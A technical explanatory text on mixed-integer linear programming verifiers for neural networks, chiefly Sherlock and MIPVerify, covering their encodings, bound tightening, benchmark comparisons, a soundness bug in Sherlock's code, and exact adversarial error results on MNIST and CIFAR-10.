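| 5 | 8 × 10 | 50% | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 80% | 44 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 95% | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 5% | 99 | 32 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 40% | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The 99 out of 100 result is less impressive than it looks because the networks are so sparse. With ten inputs and 5% of the weights non-zero, about 60% of the first-layer neurons have no connection to any input, so their output is constant. Ordinary trained networks are dense, and Sherlock solved none of the 250-neuron networks once half the weights were non-zero.

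The comparison with Reluplex is also less one-sided than the totals suggest. Many Reluplex runs ended in a software error before the time limit, and Sherlock had missed eight of the 12 networks that Reluplex solved at 50% in the smaller architecture.

Sherlock averaged only 2 to 24 rounds per solved network, depending on the architecture, although one network took 407. The eight solved networks with 250 neurons and 20% non-zero weights averaged two rounds and 355 seconds, so the time was spent on slow individual queries rather than on a large number of them.

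Dutta and colleagues then tested Sherlock on six networks they had trained on functions of two inputs. Sherlock took 1.9 seconds on the smallest, with 100 neurons, and almost ten minutes on the largest, with 1,500. Reluplex timed out after an hour on four of the six.

Developers of rival tools later used these six times as a benchmark. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, reported that their tool DeepGO was 36 times faster than Sherlock. DeepGO uses a limit on how fast the output can change to bound it between sampled points. Ruan and colleagues trained new networks, used a looser tolerance of 0.01, and took Sherlock's times from the 2017 paper, which they believed came from a workstation more powerful than their notebook. But Dutta and colleagues attribute those six times to a three-core MacBook Pro with 8 GB of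 memory, and say the workstation ran the random networks.

The factor of 36 therefore does not measure the difference between the methods. Having only two inputs also favors DeepGO, because its running time grows almost exponentially with the number of inputs, according to *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). That paper reports a 108-fold speed-up over Sherlock for another tool, DeepQuant, on six ReLU networks with the same set-up.

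The 2017 paper also tests an MNIST network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, and 10 outputs. Dutta and colleagues first used gradient search without MILP to find perturbations that turned a 0 into an 8 and a 1 into a 2. Then they let the pixels in a 5 × 10 block in the top left corner of an image of a 5 vary, and used Sherlock to compute the range of each of the ten scores. The score for 5 stayed between 9.62 and 13.4. The highest score any other digit could reach was 5.71, for the digit 3, so no change to the block could alter the label.

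This result is proven, but only for one image and changes to 50 of its 784 pixels, in a corner that is normally blank in MNIST. It does not establish robustness in the usual sense, where every pixel may change by up to ε.

### Sixteen networks against a single MILP

The 2017 experiments left open whether the climbs helped at all, since Reluplex works on a different principle. In the 2018 version, Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with a "monolithic" MILP, in which Gurobi maximises the output of the same encoding in one run. They had worked out when the climbs should pay off. If the single MILP explores $N_1$ nodes and Sherlock's queries explore $N_2$ in total, Sherlock wins when

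$$N_1 T_{lp} > N_2 T_{lp} + K T_{loc},$$

where $T_{lp}$ is the average time for one LP relaxation, $K$ the number of climbs and $T_{loc}$ the average time for a climb. A new starting solution can also change the solver's later choices, so they could not predict $N_2$ and had to measure it.

The experiments covered 16 networks with two to four inputs and between 100 and 6,845 neurons. Some approximated simple functions, and the others came from control systems. The tolerance was 0.05. All experiments ran on a 24-core server. The reported times are CPU time summed over all cores, so the 23-core figures are not elapsed times. Half of the results follow, with the number of search nodes in brackets.

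| Neurons | Sherlock, 1 core | Single MILP, 1 core | Sherlock, 23 cores | Single MILP, 23 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6 s (95) | 0.2 s (53) | 1.5 s (189) | 0.5 s (43) |
| 778 | 12.5 s (12) | 4.3 s (73) | 18.3 s (114) | 1 min 11 s (2) |
| 1,000 | 1 min 20 s (4,800) | 36 s (5,300) | 3 min 52 s (32,000) | 3 min 52 s (3,000) |
| 2,292 | 8 min (2,300) | 1 h 1 min (16,000) | 24 min (1,800) | 3 h 46 min (24,000) |
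| 2,340 | 17 min (24,000) | 19 min (19,000) | 50 min (46,000) | 1 h 26 min (60,000) |
| 3,057 | 1 h 7 min (15,000) | 15 h 1 min (150,000) | 4 h 10 min (22,000) | 61 h 8 min (66,000) |
| 3,822 | 5 h 57 min (30,000) | timeout | 72 h 39 min (84,000) | 111 h 35 min (110,000) |
| 6,845 | 3 min 27 s (1) | timeout | 2 min 51 s (1) | timeout |

The single-core runs are the cleaner test, because parallel threads can explore nodes that a sequential search would have skipped. On one core, the single MILP was faster on eight of the ten smaller networks, usually by seconds. Sherlock was faster on all six networks with more than 1,000 neurons, by margins ranging from about 10% at 2,340 neurons to a factor of 13 at 3,057. Dutta and colleagues write that Sherlock also explored fewer nodes on all six, but their table shows that it explored more on the 2,340-neuron network.

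On 23 cores, Sherlock used less CPU time on 14 of the 16 networks, tied on one and lost on one. But it explored fewer nodes on only seven of the 15 networks that both methods finished. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to Gurobi's parallel heuristics.

The 6,845-neuron network is the paper's most prominent example and probably its easiest large case. The first climb reached the maximum, and the LP relaxation alone proved that no output was higher by δ or more, so Gurobi never had to branch. The single MILP timed out on the same network, presumably because Gurobi lacked a good enough solution to finish. This is the clearest sign that the climbs find solutions Gurobi has trouble finding by itself, but it doesn't show that Sherlock can search through the states of 6,845 neurons.

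Reluplex had an easier task this time because it only had to confirm the range Sherlock had already found. It did so for six networks, taking between 9 seconds and 1 hour 35 minutes, and stopped with an internal error on the other ten.

Without the gradient searches, Gurobi can fail to solve the encoding even for a much smaller network. In *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) merged neurons within each layer, replaced single weights with intervals wide enough to cover all the merged neurons, and extended Sherlock's constraints to the resulting networks. The merged networks gave wider output ranges but were quicker to solve. Gurobi did not return an answer for one of the original, unmerged ACAS Xu networks, which has 300 ReLUs.

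### An undecided search counted as a proof

Sherlock's theorem assumes that Gurobi always either finds an input or proves that there is none. Stuart and Duggirala (2019), in *Comparison of Two Approaches for Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the program did not enforce this. Gurobi sometimes stopped without doing either, and the code then returned $u$ as if Gurobi had proved it to be an upper bound, so the program was not guaranteed to be sound even though the algorithm is. In the 2018 formulation, where Gurobi maximises the output, the code could safely have returned the upper bound that Gurobi had proved by the time it stopped, as Fischetti and Jo did with CPLEX.

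They found the fault while testing an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. For four images and four values of ε, from 0.02 to 0.05, they checked whether adding between 0 and ε to each pixel could change the label. Sherlock took about 8,000 seconds for each of the 16 combinations and verified nine. An incomplete verifier that encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope, a kind of symmetric polytope, took less than a second per combination and verified 11.

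Gurobi's undecided runs affected two of Sherlock's nine proofs, for two different images at ε = 0.02. Neither answer was wrong, since the zonotope method also proved both images robust at that radius. Still, two unsupported proofs out of nine is a lot for a tool whose purpose is to give guarantees, and someone without a second verifier would not have noticed. (Rounding errors inside Gurobi are a separate problem.)

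Each combination took more than two hours, even though the network has only 60 hidden neurons, about a hundredth as many as the largest one in the 2018 experiments. All 784 of this network's inputs could vary, compared with at most four in the control networks.

The zonotope method produced two more proofs than Sherlock, even though it approximates and Sherlock computes each score's range almost exactly. Undecided runs may have contributed, but a more likely explanation is that Sherlock computed the range of each score separately.

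### Scores that rise and fall together

Suppose a classifier has two scores, $y_1 = s$ and $y_2 = s - 0.5$, where $s$ takes every value from 0 to 1 as the image varies. The first score is always higher by 0.5, so the label never changes. But their ranges, [0, 1] for $y_1$ and [−0.5, 0.5] for $y_2$, overlap. The ranges alone therefore allow $y_1 = 0.2$ and $y_2 = 0.4$, a pair that no image produces.

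Dutta and colleagues (2017) wrongly state that a label is possible if and only if some combination of scores, each taken from its own range, makes that label's score the highest. Such a combination must exist if the label is possible, because any image that receives the label produces one. But one can also exist when the label is impossible, as in the example, where the combination (0.2, 0.4) favours the second label although no image receives it.

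Proofs of robustness based on separate ranges are therefore valid, including the one for the image of a 5, where the ranges were far apart. Overlapping ranges do not show whether the network is robust, so a verifier that compares ranges this way is incomplete even when the ranges are exact.

The remedy is to return to range queries on score differences. The layer that produces the scores is linear, so $y_2 - y_1$ is also a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. One can subtract one row of weights from the other, treat the result as a single-output network, and run Sherlock on it. In the example the difference is always −0.5, so Sherlock returns an upper bound of $-0.5 + \delta$, which is negative for any δ below 0.5 and proves that the first label always scores higher. For ten digits this takes nine searches, whereas comparing separate ranges takes ten, one for the lowest value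 of the true score and nine for the highest values of the others.

*Sherlock*, the 2019 tool paper by Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, describes "template polyhedra", for which the user lists any linear combinations of the outputs and the tool bounds each one to within the tolerance. They developed this for control systems, where the outputs are quantities such as position and speed, and a box made from a separate range for each output can be far too large.

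Sherlock was used mainly on controllers. Its simplest application is to bound a single command. With the 2017 version, Dutta and colleagues showed that a network with 500 hidden neurons, controlling a system with three state variables, always gave a command between −2.69 and 3.01. Checking behaviour over time also requires a model of the controlled system, so they trained a second network to approximate it. They then chained copies of the two networks, much as NSVerify does, and computed ranges for the state after each step. Starting from a small box of initial states, they continued until the range of every state variable lay within 0.05 of its target. As with NSVerify, the proof applies to the approximate model, not the original equations.

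The tool paper also covers an artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes. A network predicts blood glucose one hour ahead from three hours of glucose and insulin readings, and Sherlock's method finds insulin doses that keep the prediction within the healthy range.

Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Demo Abstract : Sherlock*, combined the tool with Flow*, a program that encloses the solutions of differential equations, so that they could work with the actual equations. They tested the combination on 11 systems, the largest a quadrotor model with 17 variables. Passing plain intervals between the two programs failed on all of them, because the interval for a command contains no information about which state produced it. The combination worked on all 11 after they replaced the interval with a polynomial in the state variables plus an error bound.

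## MIPVerify: tighten the bounds, then solve

Dutta and colleagues made Gurobi's search easier by finding good solutions for it. Tjeng and colleagues instead tightened the bounds, as Fischetti and Jo had, with two changes. They computed new bounds for each image, using only the perturbations allowed around it, and they refined a neuron's bounds only while tighter ones could still simplify the MILP.

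A query consists of a trained network, an image with its correct label, and a set of allowed perturbations, such as changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel. MIPVerify's build stage computes bounds on the pre-activations and writes the MILP, which the solve stage passes to a solver. Besides fully connected layers and ReLUs, the network can contain convolutions, average pooling, residual shortcut connections, batch normalisation and dropout. These additional operations are all linear in a trained network, so they need no binary variables.

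### Interval arithmetic first, LPs only where they can help

MIPVerify can bound a pre-activation in three ways:

- Interval arithmetic takes only a few matrix operations, but gives the loosest bounds.
- An LP uses all the constraints on the earlier layers, with their binary variables relaxed. The upper bound takes one LP and the lower bound another.
- A MILP uses the same constraints and keeps the binary variables. It finds the best possible bound if it finishes, but can take far longer.

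In the paper's experiments, Tjeng and colleagues went no further than LPs. Even those add up, since a network with several thousand ReLUs could need thousands of LPs for every image. Their remedy, "progressive bounds tightening", starts with the cheapest method and stops as soon as the neuron's sign is settled:

```
bounds_for_relu(neuron):
    l = -infinity
    u = +infinity
    for method in [interval arithmetic, LP]:
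        u = min(u, upper bound found by method)
        if u <= 0: return l, u     # always inactive, output is 0
        l = max(l, lower bound found by method)
        if l >= 0: return l, u     # always active, output equals input
    return l, u                    # unstable, needs a binary variable
```

If the upper bound is zero or less, the procedure does not compute the lower bound. In the first hidden layer, it always stops after interval arithmetic, which gives the best possible bounds there.

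Stopping early does not loosen the MILP. Suppose interval arithmetic bounds a neuron's input between 0.5 and 40 when the true range is 3 to 5. The neuron is always active, so the MILP encodes it as $y = x$ and uses neither bound. Interval arithmetic does use the 40 in the next layer, where it may fail to show that a neuron is always active or always inactive. The next step for that neuron is an LP, which uses $y = x$ and the constraints on $x$ instead of the 40, so the loose bound causes at most a few extra LPs.

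Other bounding methods fit into the same loop. Tjeng and colleagues suggest adding one that falls between interval arithmetic and LPs in both speed and tightness, which could further reduce the number of LPs to solve.

According to the *Core Operations* page of MIPVerify's documentation, if the solver runs out of time before finding the best bound, the code keeps the tighter of the interval bound and the best bound the solver has proved so far. If the solver stops early for any other reason, the code issues a warning and uses the interval bound. Both bounds are valid, so an unfinished run at this stage cannot lead to a false proof, although it could in Sherlock.

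### The bounds of the small network

In the small network, the first layer keeps its interval bounds, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ both get binary variables.

For $g_2$, the interval [0, 3] already shows that the value is never negative, so the procedure stops there. An LP would reduce the upper bound from 3 to 8/3, but neither number would appear in the MILP.

For $g_1$, the interval [−1, 2] includes both negative and positive values, so the procedure runs two LPs. The LP for the upper bound again gives 2. The LP for the lower bound minimises $h_1 - h_2$ and finds −2/3 at $p = 0, q = 0$, where the relaxation allows $h_2 = 2/3$ with $h_1 = 0$.

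| Neuron | Interval arithmetic | LP | True range | Binary variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | [−1, 2] | [−2/3, 2] | [0, 2] | yes, though it needs none |
| $g_2$ | [0, 3] | not run | [0, 2] | no |

The pre-activation of $g_1$ is never negative, because $p \geq 0$ implies $p + q \geq -p + q$, and therefore $h_1 \geq h_2$. The LP relaxes $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, so its lower bound is negative and $g_1$ keeps an unnecessary binary variable. Solving a MILP for the lower bound would give 0, and the variable could be removed. On a real network, though, solving that MILP might take more time than removing the variable would save.

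The two LPs still tighten the relaxation. When the pre-activation of $g_1$ is 0, the relaxation lets $g_1$ output up to 2/3 with a lower bound of −1, but only up to 1/2 with a lower bound of −2/3.

### Separate bounds against a single constant

MIPVerify uses separate values of $l$ and $u$ in each ReLU's constraints, where most of the earlier tools used one constant $M$ for both. For $h_1$, with $l = -1$ and $u = 2$, a single constant would have to be $M = 2$. At a pre-activation of 0 the true output is 0, and the largest outputs the two relaxations allow are

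$$\frac{-lu}{u-l} = \frac{2}{3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{M}{2} = 1.$$

The two agree when the interval is symmetric, and the gap between them widens as the interval becomes more lopsided. If $l$ were −0.1 instead of −1, separate bounds would allow an output of about 0.095, while the single constant would still allow 1. A neuron with a lopsided interval is almost stable, so a single constant loses the most information about the neurons whose states are easiest to guess.

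Tjeng and colleagues call the encoding with separate bounds "sharp". Its relaxation is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$, so no linear constraint on $x$ and $y$ alone can tighten it. But $x$ is a weighted sum of earlier variables, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that constraints involving those variables can tighten the relaxation further.

### Labels that cannot win

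The last layer computes one score per label. A label matters only if some allowed perturbation could give it the highest score, so the build stage also bounds the scores and removes any label whose upper bound is below another label's lower bound. It uses interval arithmetic first, then LPs only for the labels that remain.

Suppose an image shows a cat, and the score bounds are 4 to 6 for "cat", 1 to 5 for "dog", 2 to 4.5 for "frog" and −1 to 3 for "ship". "Ship" can never have the highest score, because its score is at most 3 and the score for "cat" is at least 4. If the bounds rule out every wrong label this way, the image is robust and no search is necessary.

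Here "dog" and "frog" remain, and the MILP needs a variable $y$ equal to the higher of their two scores. For the maximum of any number of candidates $x_i$ with bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$, Tjeng and colleagues use one binary variable $a_i$ per candidate and the constraints

$$y \ge x_i, \qquad y \le x_i + (1-a_i)(u_{-i} - l_i), \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1,$$

where $u_{-i}$ is the largest upper bound among the other candidates. For scores $s_d$ and $s_f$ this gives

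$$y \ge s_d, \quad y \ge s_f, \quad y \le s_d + 3.5(1-a_d), \quad y \le s_f + 3(1-a_f), \quad a_d + a_f = 1.$$

If $a_d = 1$, the constraints force $y = s_d$, and $y \ge s_f$ then requires "dog" to score at least as high as "frog". The constraint $y \le s_f + 3$ excludes nothing, because $s_f$ is at least 2 and $y$ is at most 5. The case $a_f = 1$ works the same way. The encoding also handles max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch of an image.

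Encoding the maximum lets a single MILP search for a counterexample with any wrong label. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead uses a separate MILP for each wrong label to compute exact robustness radii.

Combining target labels can save a lot of time. One of MIPVerify's example notebooks takes an MNIST image of a 7 and looks for the closest image that a small network classifies as something else. Gurobi's solve time was 532 seconds when the target was 8, 45 seconds when it was 9, and 24 seconds when either was allowed. The closest image classified as 9 is less than half as far away as the closest one classified as 8. Once the solver had found the closer image, it could discard any part of the search that contained only more distant images, including all those classified as 8.

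### Two questions for the solver

A user might first want to know whether any counterexample exists within a radius ε. Any solution to the MILP is a counterexample, so answering this question requires no objective.

The user can also ask for the nearest counterexample. MIPVerify then minimizes the distance between the two images, which it can measure in three ways.

The $l_1$ distance is the sum of all pixel changes. Absolute values are not linear, so the MILP gets one extra variable $\delta_j$ per pixel:

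$$\min \sum_j \delta_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_j \ge x'_j - x_j, \quad \delta_j \ge x_j - x'_j.$$

The constraints only require $\delta_j$ to be at least $|x'_j - x_j|$, but minimising the sum pushes it down to exactly that value. The $l_\infty$ distance needs one extra variable $e$ for the whole image:

$$\min e \quad \text{subject to} \quad e \ge x'_j - x_j, \quad e \ge x_j - x'_j \quad \text{for every pixel } j.$$

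Neither of these adds a binary variable. For the $l_2$ distance, the objective is $\sum_j (x'_j - x_j)^2$, whose minimum is the square of the distance. This objective needs no extra variables, but it makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program, which not every MILP solver can handle.

The choice of distance can change which counterexample is nearest. In the small network, start from $p = 0.5, q = 0$, where $g_2$ is 0.5, and count any input with $g_2 \ge 1.5$ as a counterexample. Under $l_1$ the nearest is $p = 0.5, q = 0.75$, at a distance of 0.75. Only $q$ changes, and both first-layer neurons are active there, so $g_2 = 2q = 1.5$. Under $l_\infty$ the nearest is $p = 1, q = 0.5$, where both inputs have changed by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. That point is also the nearest under $l_2$, at about 0.71.

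The image is robust at any radius ε smaller than the distance to its nearest adversarial example and not at any larger one, so finding that distance resolves the radius question for every ε. Tjeng and colleagues note that the distance can also be found by binary search, using repeated radius queries. A single radius query usually takes much less computation than finding the distance, because many ReLUs can be fixed as active or inactive before the solver begins its search when the radius is small.

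The claim that MIPVerify is two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex comes from a comparison with other verifiers on the nearest-counterexample question, using small MNIST networks with layers of 20 neurons. The Reluplex times are from a 2018 paper by Weng and colleagues, so different hardware may explain part of the gap, though it is unlikely to explain a factor of 100 or more on its own.

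In the same experiment, the best lower bound that any incomplete verifier proved under $l_\infty$ was less than half the true distance. A network that is robust at 0.1 would therefore be certified only up to 0.05.

### Switching off one part at a time

None of the four earlier MILP verifiers had public code, according to Tjeng and colleagues, so they approximated those designs by removing features from MIPVerify one by one and timed each reduced version.

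The test network has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, with 4,804 ReLUs in total. Kolter and Wong had trained it to resist perturbations of MNIST images up to ε = 0.1. Their method uses a convex relaxation of the network to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and trains the network to reduce that bound. MIPVerify ran Gurobi 7.5.2 on a machine with eight virtual processors at 2.2 GHz and 8 GB of memory, and the solve stage was limited to 1,200 seconds per image.

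| Version | Build time | Solve time | Total | Mean search nodes | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| LPs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds valid for all images | 1.49 s, plus 3,593 s once | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Symmetric bounds, $-M$ and $M$ | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

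In the full version, computing the bounds takes almost all of the runtime. For over 95% of the images, Gurobi then finds a proof or a counterexample without branching.

Progressive tightening halves the total time without changing the number of search nodes, as expected if stopping early does not weaken the MILP.

In the third row, the bounds hold for every possible image, as Fischetti and Jo's did, and the limit of ε is applied only after the bounds are fixed. The 3,593 seconds average less than half a second per image over the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set. But far fewer ReLUs are stable over all possible images than within 0.1 of one image, and the search takes about 700 times as long.

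From this, Tjeng and colleagues expected MIPVerify to be at least ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo's tool. The stand-in only approximates their tool, because Fischetti and Jo tightened their bounds with MILPs and the stand-in used only LPs.

The last row, which uses a single constant $M$ for each neuron, shows the largest effect and is the hardest to interpret. The build stage takes 97% of the time, though one would expect the looser relaxation to slow the search instead. At this radius the full version leaves only about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs unstable, and loosening the relaxation of those 121 seems too small a change to make the build stage 1,300 times slower.

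A more likely explanation is that stable ReLUs were encoded as unstable ones. A neuron with bounds 1 and 3 is always active, but replacing the bounds with −3 and 3 gives it an unnecessary binary variable and makes every later LP larger and looser. The MIPVerify repository has one branch named for symmetric bounds and another for symmetric bounds "when unstable", so the developers treated these as different experiments.

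If the published row comes from the harsher version, it overstates the runtime of the design that Cheng and colleagues used, which had one constant per neuron but no binary variables for stable ReLUs. It would understate the runtime for Lomuscio and Maganti and for Sherlock, which used a single, looser constant for the whole network. At 4,598 seconds per image, the full test set would take 532 days on this machine, so the row probably rests on a sample of images.

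Tjeng and colleagues concluded that MIPVerify should be several orders of magnitude faster than the three tools with symmetric bounds. The experiment supports this only as a comparison of encodings. It leaves out the techniques those tools used to help the solver, such as Sherlock's gradient search and the branching priorities of Cheng and colleagues. It also covers only one network, whose training method favours bounds from convex relaxations.

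### The Julia package

MIPVerify is a package for Julia, a programming language for numerical work. It builds its MILPs with JuMP, a Julia library for describing optimisation problems. JuMP does not solve them itself, so users need to install a solver separately (JuMP, *Installation Guide*). Because JuMP translates the same model for different solvers, users can switch solvers by changing little more than one argument.

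The notebooks use a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 ReLUs, and 10 outputs, which classifies 96.95% of the MNIST test images correctly. This call, adapted from them, takes the first test image, a 7, and looks for the closest image within 0.05 that the network would classify as a 9:

```julia
using MIPVerify, Gurobi

net   = MIPVerify.get_example_network_params("MNIST.n1")
mnist = MIPVerify.read_datasets("MNIST")
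image = MIPVerify.get_image(mnist.test.images, 1)

result = MIPVerify.find_adversarial_example(
    net, image, 10, Gurobi.Optimizer, Dict("OutputFlag" => 0);
    norm_order = Inf,
    pp = MIPVerify.LInfNormBoundedPerturbationFamily(0.05),
    tightening_algorithm = lp)

result[:SolveStatus]
```

The target is 10 because Julia counts from 1, so label 9 has index 10. `norm_order = Inf` selects the $l_\infty$ distance, `pp` sets the allowed perturbations, and `OutputFlag` turns off Gurobi's log. To search for any wrong label, the user passes the correct label's index, 8, and sets `invert_target_selection` to true.

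The nearest image that the network classifies as a 9 is 0.046085 away. With the radius reduced to 0.03, the same search took 0.6 seconds and ended with the status `INFEASIBLE_OR_UNBOUNDED`. A distance can't be negative, so the problem can't be unbounded, and the status must mean that no such image exists within that radius. This rules out only the label 9, but a separate search over all wrong labels also gave 0.046085, so the network classifies every image within 0.03 of this one as a 7.

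MIPVerify's *Quickstart* checks the counterexample by running it through the network. The scores are 4.288351484573889 for 7 and 4.288351484573882 for 9, so the correct label, 7, still scores slightly higher. The notebook treats this as a success, which is correct up to rounding, because the nearest counterexample normally lies exactly on the border between two labels, where their scores tie. *Single Image*, the documentation page for this function, warns about such ties and offers a `margin` option, which requires the target label's score to exceed the others by a chosen amount. It also describes an alternative objective, `worst`, which finds the counterexample that gives the target label the largest lead over the other labels.

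The notebooks also show that more work on the bounds does not always pay. Without any limit on the perturbation, the search for the nearest 9 took these times with Gurobi 9.0.2 on four threads:

| Method for the bounds | Total time | Main solve | Search nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 52.2 s | 52.1 s | 3,276 |
| LP | 43.8 s | 43.0 s | 2,020 |
| MILP | 359.8 s | 59.2 s | 2,616 |

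All three methods left all 60 ReLUs unstable because the input could be any image. The MILPs took five minutes to solve and eliminated no binary variables.

With the search limited to a radius of 0.05, MILP bounds left only 26 binary variables, and Gurobi finished the main solve in 2.5 seconds after 70 nodes. But the whole run took 55 seconds, compared with 14 seconds with LP bounds. MILP bounds are still the package's default, with a limit of 20 seconds per bound, so a user who wants the 2017 paper's set-up has to select `lp`.

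Solve time also depends on the distance metric. Starting from the same image with no limit on the perturbation, Gurobi took 43 seconds to find the nearest image classified as a 9 under $l_\infty$, 56 under $l_1$ and 815 under $l_2$. The distances were, in that order, 0.046, 4.64 and 0.705, which are not comparable because each uses a different norm.

A user who doesn't need the exact distance can stop the search earlier. After 10 seconds of the $l_\infty$ search with LP bounds, Gurobi had found a 9 at a distance of 0.205 but had not proved any lower bound above zero. One option stops the search once Gurobi finds a counterexample closer than a chosen distance, and another stops it once Gurobi proves that none is closer. With a threshold of 0.02, the second option took 29 seconds.

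MIPVerify can also restrict perturbations to a blur, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of those around it. More generally, it handles any set of perturbed images that linear constraints can describe, or a union of several such sets.

Measuring adversarial error requires repeating the query for thousands of images. MIPVerify's *Batch Processing* describes a function that does this and writes each result to a summary file. If the run is interrupted, the function can continue from that file. It can also rerun only the undecided images, for example with a longer time limit, or only those whose counterexample might not be the nearest.

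### How much depends on the solver

Tjeng and colleagues also tried two open-source solvers, Cbc and GLPK, on the network from the ablation, again at ε = 0.1:

| Solver | Proved range for the adversarial error | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% exactly | 3.52 s |
| Cbc | 4.30% to 4.82% | 18.92 s |
| GLPK | 3.50% to 7.30% | 35.78 s |

Before MIPVerify, the known range for this network was 4.11% to 5.82%. The lower bound came from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient towards a misclassification, and the upper bound came from Kolter and Wong's incomplete verifier. MIPVerify improved both bounds when it used the Cbc solver. With GLPK, both bounds were worse than the earlier ones, so the complete verifier gave less information than PGD and the incomplete verifier together.

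GLPK's mean time is probably too low. GLPK timed out on almost 4% of the images, and at 1,200 seconds each, those timeouts alone would bring the mean to about 46 seconds. Either the GLPK runs had a shorter limit, or the mean excludes the timeouts.

MIPVerify's documentation now recommends Gurobi for users with a licence and otherwise HiGHS, a free solver that was not in the original comparison. Any other MILP solver that JuMP supports should also work. HiGHS can answer the radius question and find the nearest counterexample under $l_1$ or $l_\infty$, but not under $l_2$. AMPL's *HiGHS Changelog* confirmed in October 2026 that HiGHS still cannot solve problems that combine a quadratic objective with integer variables.

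Researchers still build on the package. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) extended it to verify several similar images at once. Their tool, BaVerLy, computes bounds for each image separately up to a middle layer, then combines the images in one MILP for the remaining layers, with a binary variable for each image. If the MILP has no solution, all the images are robust. If it has one, the binary variables identify the image that may not be robust, and BaVerLy runs MIPVerify on that image alone, reusing the bounds it already computed. On sets of about 100 images from the same class, BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average than MIPVerify alone.

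Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen ran both tools with Gurobi 12.0.1, using eight threads per MILP and stopping at the first counterexample. Even so, MIPVerify took 27.9 hours to process 100 MNIST images at ε = 0.1 on a convolutional network with 3,604 ReLUs. That is about 17 minutes per image, compared with 3.52 seconds in the ablation on a larger network. They had trained their network on adversarial examples, which tends to leave many more ReLUs unstable than Kolter and Wong's method does.

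A MILP solver is still faster for some problems. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies robustness when an attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. It encodes the cases it cannot settle by other means as MILPs and passes them to Gurobi. On the smallest network in the benchmark, with three pixels allowed to change, replacing Gurobi with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier based on bound propagation, made FocusBranch ten times slower on average.

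## What MIPVerify decided on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The final 2019 version of the MIPVerify paper contains the first exact adversarial errors for MNIST classifiers under $l_\infty$ perturbations. Tjeng and colleagues ran the verifier on eleven networks, nine for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, each at a single radius and over the full test set of 10,000 images. They used the machine from the ablation and again stopped the solve stage after 1,200 seconds per image. For five of the networks, the verifier produced either a proof of robustness or a counterexample for every image.

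### Eleven networks and their results

The networks have five shapes:

- 1 × 500: one hidden layer of 500 neurons.
- 2 × 200: two hidden layers of 200 neurons.
- Small convolutional: the shape from the ablation, with 16 and 32 filters in its two convolutional layers.
- Large convolutional: four convolutional layers with 32, 32, 64 and 64 filters, then two layers of 512 neurons.
- Residual: nine convolutional layers in four blocks with shortcut connections, then layers of 4,096 and 1,000 neurons.

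They also come from three training methods meant to make networks robust. "Convex" training is Kolter and Wong's method, which also produced the ablation's network. "Semidefinite" training, by Raghunathan and colleagues, also minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but computes it with a semidefinite program, which generalises a linear program to matrices of variables. "Adversarial" training, by Madry and colleagues, involves no proof. It uses PGD to perturb the training images and trains the network to classify them correctly. Both adversarially trained networks here also had an $l_1$ penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights towards zero.

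| Dataset and ε | Network | Training | ReLUs | Test error | Adversarial error, lower bound | Upper bound | Mean time | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large convolutional | convex | 48,064 | 1.19% | 2.73% | 2.74% | 46.3 s | 0.01% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small convolutional | convex | 4,804 | 1.89% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 3.5 s | none |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 0.96% | 4.21% | 7.21% | 135.7 s | 3.00% |
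| MNIST, 0.1 | 2 × 200 | adversarial | 400 | 4.02% | 9.74% | 9.74% | 3.7 s | none |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1 × 500 | semidefinite | 500 | 4.18% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 312.4 s | 16.45% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Small convolutional | convex | 4,804 | 4.23% | 10.68% | 10.68% | 7.3 s | none |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large convolutional | convex | 48,064 | 11.16% | 24.12% | 24.19% | 98.8 s | 0.07% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small convolutional | convex | 4,804 | 11.40% | 25.79% | 25.79% | 5.1 s | none |
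| MNIST, 0.4 | Small convolutional | convex | 4,804 | 26.13% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 5.1 s | none |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small convolutional | convex | 6,244 | 39.14% | 49.84% | 50.20% | 22.4 s | 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual | convex | 107,496 | 72.93% | 77.29% | 77.60% | 15.2 s | 0.31% |

The times include the build and solve stages. At 3.5 seconds per image, a full test set takes about ten hours, which Tjeng and colleagues compare with the time it takes to train the network on one graphics processor. The 1 × 500 network would take 36 days on the same machine, though spreading the images over several machines would shorten this.

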